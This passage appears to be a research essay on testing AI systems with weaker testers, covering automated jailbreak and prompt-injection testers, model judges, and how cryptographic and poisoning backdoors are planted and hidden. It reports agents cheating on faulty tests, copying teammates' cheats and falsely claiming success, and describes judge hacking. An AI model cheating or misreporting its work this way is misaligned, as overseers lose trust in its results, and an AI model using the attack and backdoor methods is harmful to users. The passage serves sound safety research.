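Reading the target's written reasoning, a form of grey-box access, can partly make up for a tester's lack of ability. When Kurakin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash this access in the same experiment, its success rate against Argon rose from zero to 8%.

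Records of earlier attacks also helped. Against a copy of itself, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 9% of scenarios without any records, 27% with a collection of strategies that had worked on an older model, and 39% when it started with an empty collection and added each new success. The ready-made collection made almost no difference when Argon was the tester, presumably because Argon could work out similar strategies itself. But recording its own successes raised Argon's success rate from 65% to 95%.

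OpenAI has trained a tester at the opposite extreme from Slingshot. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it to attack a varied group of targets that were learning to resist. Training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

One comparison used scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 with no specialist training did about as well as the human participants when it had to write an attack without querying the target. It did better when it could try attacks and revise them, and GPT-Red did best. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier ones but made little progress on the harder ones. So specialist training helps even when the tester is already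 a frontier model.

Wallace and colleagues also found that training against a single target often left the tester with a narrow set of attacks. Training against varied targets forced it to look for each target's particular weakness. This may partly explain why Slingshot, which trained against one model, transferred so unevenly.

### What small and frontier testers cost

A small tester is cheaper per attempt, but each attempt also requires running the target. The expected cost of one success is

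(cost of the tester's attempt + cost of running the target) / hit rate.

Using a small tester saves proportionally less as the target's runs get longer and more expensive. Suppose an attempt costs one cent with a small tester and one dollar with a frontier model. If the target is a chatbot whose reply costs one cent, the total is $0.02 with the small tester and $1.01 with the frontier model, so the frontier model must have a hit rate about 50 times as high to be worth using. If the target is an agent that costs one dollar per run, the totals are $1.01 and $2.00, and a hit rate about twice as high is enough.

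Training Slingshot took 156 processor-hours, a fixed cost of about $310 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Training reduced the average number of attempts before a first success by 51, so on an agent that costs $1 per run, it would pay for itself after about six successful tasks. But Slingshot was trained against an open model that anyone can run. Training against a commercial agent would mean paying for every run, and those runs could easily cost more than the processor time.

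Ready-made models can serve as testers without further training. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models attack nine widely used models through conversation, and concluded that jailbreaking had become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. One of the four attackers was Grok 3 Mini, so the tester need not be the largest model available.

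Human testers can also be cheap, at least for the organiser. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the participants' time and the cost of running the models.

### Capability or safeguards

More capable models are usually newer, and their developers have usually put more work into protecting them. The capability-gap curve can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that protection, because it uses the target's exam score to stand for both.

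The best evidence on the effect of safeguards alone comes from comparing different requests to the same model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes UK AI Security Institute work in which finding a universal jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful topics. The model's capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes the difference to developers' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers that flag dangerous conversations.

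Safeguards also improved quickly, though the institute broke every model it tried. It needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The ten-minute attack was already public, so the times partly reflect what the testers happened to know.

Among frontier models, differences in capability explain little of the variation in how often attacks succeed. In the competition with 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.31 between the rate of successful attacks and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. But with so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so capability may still have a moderate effect. Davies reports that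 capability explains about 10% of the variation in robustness. A correlation of 0.31 implies the same figure, so this is probably the same result rather than independent support.

Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship, perhaps because their targets ranged from very small models to leading ones. A model that barely understands a request differs greatly from one that can reason about it, but all frontier models have been able to do so for some time. Capability may still help when safeguards are similar. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the success rate per attempt fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 1.0% for the middle one and 0.5% for the largest.

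The 2026 tournament suggests that capability alone does not protect a model from weak testers. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a test of hacking ability, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet the weakest Gemini tester broke GLM-5.3 in 92% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 24%. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows a similar split between frontier models.

Targeted training can make a model much harder to break. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate against it then fell below 4% in the competition scenarios. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train GPT-5.6's predecessors, and each model was harder to break than the one before. But a defended version of KataGo also did well against the adversaries it had trained with, then lost to one trained separately. GPT-Red's low success rate is therefore weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist testers that search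 differently.

A model trained to resist one attack can also remain vulnerable to another. Meta's SecAlign 8B is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training to ignore planted instructions. Nellessen and Kachman found that Slingshot, which gives its instructions openly in conversation, succeeded 39.2% of the time against SecAlign but only 11.5% of the time against the original Llama. They ran SecAlign without the separate channel it was designed to use for untrusted text, so the result applies more to careless deployment than to the method itself.

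A weak tester therefore has the best chance of finding the failures that developers have done least to prevent. The bank's loan agent might refuse every request to reveal customer data and still misread an unusual payslip, because safeguards against misuse don't prevent ordinary mistakes. The jailbreak and prompt-injection experiments don't measure such mistakes, so their success rates are weak evidence of how easily a small model could find them.

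## Recognising a failure once it has happened

The bank's loan agent doesn't crash when it misreads a payslip, so a tester who can't tell that the decision is wrong learns nothing from the run. Fuzzing ordinary software mostly avoids this problem because anyone can recognise a crash.

### Crashes and sanitizers

The operating system usually stops a program that tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Manès and colleagues point out that a fuzzer can detect this without modifying the program. This oracle adds almost no overhead, and the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for.

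A fuzzer that only checks for crashes misses errors that don't stop the program. Suppose a program sets aside 8 bytes for a name and copies 12 bytes into them. The last 4 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may be an address. If the new value isn't a valid address, the program will probably crash when it tries to use it. If the value is valid, the program may run to the end with a wrong result, and the fuzzer records a pass.

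Sanitizers are extra checks that a compiler builds into a test copy of a program. *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors* (2022) explains that memory sanitizers put a check before every read and write. One of them, AddressSanitizer, marks the memory around each object as forbidden. In the earlier example, it would stop the program at the ninth byte, whatever the byte's value. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) describes other sanitizers that detect uninitialised memory, conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time, and sums too large for the space that holds them. All these sanitizers turn a silent error into a crash, so the fuzzer doesn't have to change.

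Sanitizers can be faulty too. *UBfuzz* (2024) reports 31 bugs in the sanitizers of GCC and LLVM.

One sanitizer can check thousands of programs because the same memory rules apply to a text editor and a video player. A bad loan decision breaks rules that apply only to loans, so someone has to supply those rules or find a way to recognise the failure without them.

### Comparing two agents

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two systems that should produce the same result and investigates any difference. The Csmith paper tested compilers this way.

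Suppose the bank runs 10,000 applications through its loan agent, which decides 2% of them wrongly, and through a cheaper agent, which decides 10% wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20 applications. Each decision is a yes or a no, so the agents agree on those 20 and the errors go unnoticed. They disagree on 1,160 other applications. A person who reviews only those 1,160 can find 180 of the loan agent's 200 errors.

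The second agent can therefore be much weaker than the target, although a weaker agent creates more disagreements to review. Errors that both agents make are a bigger problem, because the comparison misses them. If the second agent also makes half of the loan agent's 200 mistakes, the comparison finds only the other 100.

Language models share errors, unlike the compilers that Csmith tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models' answers to one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

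### Comparing related inputs

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect.

For example, a tester could submit an application with a monthly income of $4,000, then submit it again with $4,500 and nothing else changed. If the agent approves the first and refuses the second, at least one decision is probably wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

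An agent that ignores income would pass this test, because its mistakes are consistent. The expected relation may also fail to hold. If this is a subsidised loan for people who earn less than $4,200, the agent was right to refuse the second application. The tester doesn't have to judge individual decisions, but still needs to know enough about lending to choose a valid relation.

### Inspecting what the agent leaves behind

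Many agents change something outside the conversation, such as a database, and a program can check the change. The simulation that tested Slingshot did this with tool calls.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such checks with model judges, which read a record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled 2,160 simulated customer conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's rules did not allow anyone to cancel it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

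Im scored every run in several ways. The most thorough method compared the final database with the correct one. A much simpler check tested only whether the task called for any change and whether the agent had made one. Im and another person also labelled 120 runs by hand. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly.

| Oracle | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
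|---|---|---|
| Change expected or not | 0 | 2 |
| Full database comparison | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rules | 0 | 40 |

There were only eleven cases, but the simplest check, which used no model, caught every forbidden change. Giving the judges the airline's and shop's rules didn't help the weaker model, and it made the stronger one reject most of the correct runs.

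The simple check passes any run in which the agent made a change when one was needed, even if the agent changed the wrong thing. Runs of this kind made up 25 of the 53 in which the human reviewers disagreed with the agent's decision about changing data. The full comparison caught 40 of those 53 runs, compared with 24 for the simple check, but it requires someone to work out the correct final database for every task.

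The bank could start with rules that cover every application. If the loan agent should never edit an applicant's record, a program can compare the records before and after each run. That would catch the agent that changes an income figure to make an application fit the rules, but it would not catch the misread payslip.

### Asking a model to judge

Model judges are popular because they can assess almost any run without a correct answer to compare it with. But they can be consistently wrong. In Im's main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when asked twice, but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the runs that failed the comparison. Asking the same judge again would therefore correct very few of its errors.

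Judges seem to rely heavily on how an agent describes its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested judges on runs from the same customer-service benchmark in which agents wrongly reported success. Given one such run and one real success, each judge rated the false success as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, even with the full task specification, compared with 50% for random guessing. The judges were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that wrongly claimed success.

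A model can instead write a program that checks the agent's work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested this with 19 models. Their programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The programs did best at checking tool calls, accepting 79% of valid solutions on average. On tasks that required inspecting the final state, they accepted only 28%. State checks are simple in principle, but models often make them too strict.

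### How 312 failures became 19

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, show how misleading automatic oracles can be. They took safety claims from documents Anthropic and OpenAI published about Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and looked for behaviour that contradicted those claims.

The study started with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A program turned these into 1,836 altered versions meant to keep the original intent, for example by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing, or naming a different social group. The test was metamorphic, meaning that a model that refused the original request should also refuse the altered one.

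Three automatic classifiers labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance by majority vote. The model had refused the original request in about 3,400 cases, and the classifiers flagged 312 of these in which it appeared to comply with the altered version. Three researchers then independently judged whether each of the 312 altered requests had kept its harmful intent and whether the model had really complied, and afterwards discussed their disagreements.

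| Result of human review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The alteration had removed the harmful intent | 159 |
| Intent unclear, or no agreement about it | 65 |
| Harmful intent kept, but compliance not confirmed | 69 |
| Harmful intent kept, and the model complied | 19 |

Most of the false alarms therefore arose when the requests were altered, before the classifiers read any replies. In a separate sample of 150 altered requests, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged requests had. The share is lower among flagged requests because a well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and the oracle counts those answers as failures. If one altered request in ten has become harmless, a proper answer would be counted as a failure in about 340 of the 3,400 cases, far more than the number of real failures.

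Repeating the tests didn't separate real failures from false alarms. When Moshood and colleagues sent the flagged requests four more times, the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliant. Repeated compliance is weaker evidence of a failure than a recurring crash is of a bug, because a harmless request will also get a helpful answer every time.

The 19 confirmed failures still contradicted six of the nine documented claims that the tests could check. The researchers reviewed only flagged cases, so the classifiers may also have missed some failures.

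### What false alarms cost

Let *p* be the target's failure rate, *d* the share of failures that the oracle detects, and *f* the share of correct runs that it wrongly flags. The number of flagged runs for each real failure found is

1 + (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*)

Suppose *d* is 80% and *f* is 5%, which is considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol did in Im's study. Suppose also that each agent run costs $1 and having a person review a flagged run costs $20.

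| Failure rate | Flagged runs per real failure | Cost of runs per real failure | Cost of reviews per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.6 | $12.50 | $31 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | $125 | $144 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | $1,250 | $1,269 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 626 | $12,500 | $12,519 |

As the target improves, *p* falls. If *f* does not fall too, the reviewer spends a growing share of their time on correct runs. A perfectly precise oracle with the same detection rate would require only one $20 review per failure found.

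False alarms also undermine fuzzing's main advantage, cheap trials. If a chatbot's replies cost one cent each, finding a 1-in-10,000 failure takes $125 of replies, but the reviews still cost about $12,500.

A tester who wants only the failure rate can avoid reviewing every flagged run. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, recommends using the judge's known error rates to correct the result. The standard formula is

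true failure rate = (share of runs flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

With the numbers above and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge flags 5.075% of runs, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the tester thinks *f* is 4.9% when it is 5%, the formula returns 0.23%. The correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones, because a small error in *f* can be larger than the failure rate.

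If the tester added a second judge with the same error rates and reviewed only the runs that both judges flagged, the flagged runs per real failure would fall from 63 to about 5 in the 1-in-1,000 case, but detection would also fall from 80% to 64%. These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models wrong answers that get past a series of checkers, which are the opposite of false alarms. If 1% of wrong answers get past every checker in a family of similar models, adding more of those checkers cannot reduce that share below 1%.

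Searching makes a judge's errors matter more. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths and rewarded them when a judge accepted their answers. With one judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The strongest judge in the main experiments accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Similarly, a tester that trains an adversary to produce whatever a judge labels a failure may collect many of the judge's mistakes. A more accurate oracle should therefore check the results, even where a weak judge is good enough to guide the search.

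### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes only one multiplication. For problems like this, a very weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger solver.

Mathematical proof is the best case. A proof checker is a program that reads proofs written in a formal language, in which every line must follow from axioms or earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. For instance, a rule allows the line "6² is even" to follow from the lines "if 6 is even, then 6² is even" and "6 is even". The checker confirms only that the earlier lines have the form the rule requires. It checks every line this way and rejects the proof if any step fails.

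AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, and proof checkers such as Lean confirmed some of those proofs although they could not have discovered them. A checker needs no mathematical insight, and the part of it that people must trust can be a small program. It checks only a proof's form, so a persuasive style doesn't help a faulty proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture, the checker may correctly accept a proof of a different, much easier theorem.

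Some of this carries over to agents. *FormalJudge* (2026) combines a language model with formal verification to detect agents that deceive their users, for example by fabricating files. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger. With formal verification, accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size tested, even when a 7-billion-parameter model was checking a 72-billion-parameter agent. A bank could write a formal rule that debt payments must stay below 40% of income, and a simple program could check every approval against it. But the program would take the income figure as given, so an approval based on the misread payslip would pass unless something else had checked that figure.

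### How well weaker models judge stronger ones

Without a formal check, wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

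Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to see, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the model that produced the answers became stronger.

Judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution 39% of the time. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that models judged answers more accurately when they could answer the question correctly themselves. Checking answers this way is of little use to a weak tester, because it requires the ability to do the target's job.

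A second copy of the strong model can sometimes help a weaker judge by criticising the first copy's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles with five pairs of a weaker judge and a stronger model. In three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with a critic than when the judge heard only from the model that gave the answer. In one of these pairs, the stronger model could solve 63% of the puzzles and the judge only 13%.

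In the other two pairs, the critics made no difference. They were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' objections without checking them. A useful critic points to something specific, such as an input on which a program gives the wrong result. The judge then has a much smaller problem, and may be able to settle it by running the program once.

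### Advice, code and research

Plausible wrong advice is hard to check because it may contain no contradiction and break no formal rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option, so consulting several of them didn't eliminate the errors. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A tester who treats agreement as proof would accept the most common misconceptions as correct.

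Failures in large code changes can be hard to recognise even though a tester can run the code, because tests cover only the cases their authors thought of, and a fault may depend on a line far from anything the agent changed. Suppose an agent rewrites how a bank rounds interest, and every existing test passes. A monthly report that adds up the rounded figures may now show a slightly wrong total, and nobody will notice unless a test checks the rounding and the report together. The programs that models wrote for *VerifierBench* accepted only 40% of valid solutions to code tasks on average, so generating more checks automatically may mainly produce more false alarms.

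Open-ended research combines these difficulties, because a report can be fluent and well organised but rest on a source that doesn't support it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges of such work by checking whether they prefer a verified run to alternatives that contain failures. Testers rarely have a verified run to compare with, but they can check details, such as whether a quotation appears in the source. It's much harder to tell whether the agent overlooked an important source, because the omission may not be visible in the report.

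### Judges that make the same mistakes

If capable models make the same mistakes, using one to check another will miss many failures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike the errors of 130 models were. A simple version of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

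If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

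The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment with nine judges, each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the small Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 10 percentage points higher on the same questions. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so the trend towards similar mistakes might be weaker or stronger for agents.

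More recent models show the same pattern on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, and converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten small open judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided only as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges, even though three different companies built them.

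The correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a small open judge's errors was only 0.07. A weak judge can therefore add information that another frontier model would not, but this doesn't always make the final verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, a majority vote of six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

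## Failures that a weak tester cannot trigger

Even a perfect oracle can't detect a failure that never happens during a test. Some failures occur only under conditions that a weak tester doesn't think of, lacks the resources to create, or can't create at all. Researchers have repeatedly produced such failures in groups of agents. For triggers that are hard to compute, the evidence is mostly proofs and thought experiments.

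### Groups of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. It used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got the faulty test to pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for exactly that test's input.

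Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of runs when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. A shared file showed each agent its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because accepted cheats probably turn up most often on problems that invite cheating. In other experiments, Vaid wrote the file in advance and chose how many accepted cheats it contained:

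| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

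Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

A tester who runs one agent without any teammates' work will measure the 7% cheating rate and miss the much higher rate in teams. The tester will therefore greatly underestimate how common cheating is in real use, much as random applications hid the loan agent's trouble with two surnames.

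Recreating this condition takes little skill. In many of the experiments, the teammates weren't running at all, and each agent just had a planted file. A tester who knows about the problem therefore needs only one agent and a text file, but the file has to be convincing. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenter. A tester could get real examples by running agents until one cheats.

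What an agent saw earlier in a conversation can also affect whether it cheats. Some agents solved one problem with an accepted cheat in view, then started a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). A tester who starts every run from scratch would miss this effect.

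Large networks are harder to imitate with a file. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and the networks used no "accepted" labels. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a tester who happened to choose that problem would have missed the failure.

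Each network took about 764 agent sessions, so at a dollar per session, 12 networks cost about $9,200. Even if cheating had spread in none of them, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it spreads in fewer than about 22% of such networks.

Teams can also do worse without anyone setting a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible on the data provided. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, with about 30 runs of each.

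With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. This pattern of larger gaps for more capable models didn't hold on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

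Because the two goals conflict, catching fewer cases is partly a choice about priorities. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard. But the run records suggest that the teams often didn't choose deliberately. Coders kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the patients it would miss or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A tester who examined each module separately might find nothing wrong.

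### Work that the tester can't set up

An agent that does research-level work may fail only during such work. Suppose a company uses an agent to plan and analyse months of drug experiments, and the agent leaves out inconvenient results when a deadline is close. To trigger this failure, a tester needs a believable project with data, earlier results and a long history, and must pay for the agent to work on it. A grammar can't generate such a project, because it only recombines what its author put in.

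Developers can best build demanding tests. Few outsiders could match the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-Red. Two of the four researchers behind *Aligning AI Teams* work at Anthropic, and their tests included a preview release of one of its models. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran thousands of agents, but only on short programming problems that allowed at most 20 tool calls each. Outsiders can evidently afford many small tests, but a realistic research project costs far more per run.

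A weak tester can get around part of this by introducing an error into work that someone else has finished. Vaid's experiments used problems from a benchmark whose creators had changed one expected value in each set of tests. Someone can make such a change without being able to solve the problem, because any code that passes all the tests must have been fitted to the wrong value.

The same trick could work for mathematics. A tester could take a published theorem, alter it so that a small counterexample exists, and ask an agent to prove the altered version. Any claimed proof must be wrong, and the tester only has to check the counterexample to know this. But the test shows only whether an agent is honest about an impossible task, not whether it makes mistakes in research that is possible or how it behaves after months on one project.

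### Triggers that are easy to check but hard to produce

A trigger is the feature of an input or situation that sets off a failure. It can be as simple as a password. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that normally answers correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The model was also trained to agree with the user whenever a question begins with a certain two-word phrase. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

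A tester with black-box access would have to guess the phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so trying them all at one cent per reply would cost $25 million. But a tester who can examine the weights may be able to read the trigger from them, as the paper's title indicates.

Guessing is hopeless if the trigger is the answer to a hard mathematical problem. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger discusses an example from Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published.

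A model could behave well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. The model can check for them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but a tester would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce such an input. If the primes have the usual length, there are roughly 10³⁰⁵ candidates, so random guessing is useless, and no known faster method is practical. Even a tester who understands the model completely can't make it fail. But if someone eventually publishes the factors, they may appear in the model's input during ordinary use.

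Checking a solution is easier than finding one, which helps a weak checker verify a proof. Here that difference puts the tester at a disadvantage, because the target only has to check.

Many other conditions would serve the same purpose. A model could fail only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint, is all zeros. Mathematicians strongly suspect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it, so a tester couldn't even show that the failure is possible.

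### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The factoring example assumes that the tester already knows the rule. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can also hide the backdoor's existence. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly, and it could sell this service to applicants.

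One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of its figures, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision.

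The theorem's only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, someone can plant such a backdoor whatever training procedure the client has asked for, and no efficient observer who sees only the model's answers can detect it. An observer is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

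An observer who can read the whole model might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't find an input that sets it off. The other version hides the backdoor even from this observer. It applies to a simple kind of network that answers yes or no according to the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

Here *x* is the input as a list of numbers. The standard algorithm draws each *g* and *b* at random and trains only the weights *w*. The attacker instead draws each *g* so that adding a secret list of numbers to *x* shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the answer flips.

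| | Signature backdoor | Hidden-pattern backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | Certain shallow networks with random features |
| What the observer may do without detecting it | Ask the model any questions | Read all the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| What someone learns from one altered input | Nothing that helps to make another | How to flip the answer on any input |

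Lattice problems ask for short combinations of given vectors in many dimensions. Cryptographers also use them to design codes that should resist quantum computers.

A clean test result therefore gives no information about what the key holder can do. The classifier can be highly accurate on real applications and still misclassify a slightly altered version of each one. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to build a network that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

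A partial defence works without detecting the backdoor. The bank can make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This neutralises the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

The proof for observers who can read the weights doesn't cover today's agents, because they run on deep networks whose layers are all trained. In practice, it mainly bears on how far to trust whoever trained the model.

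### Could ordinary training produce such a trigger?

Someone planted each of these backdoors, and ordinary training may never produce anything similar. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) partly supports this objection with a proof about attackers who can influence a model only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers.

If training on those examples installs the attacker's rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So the attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

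Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was above a threshold. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

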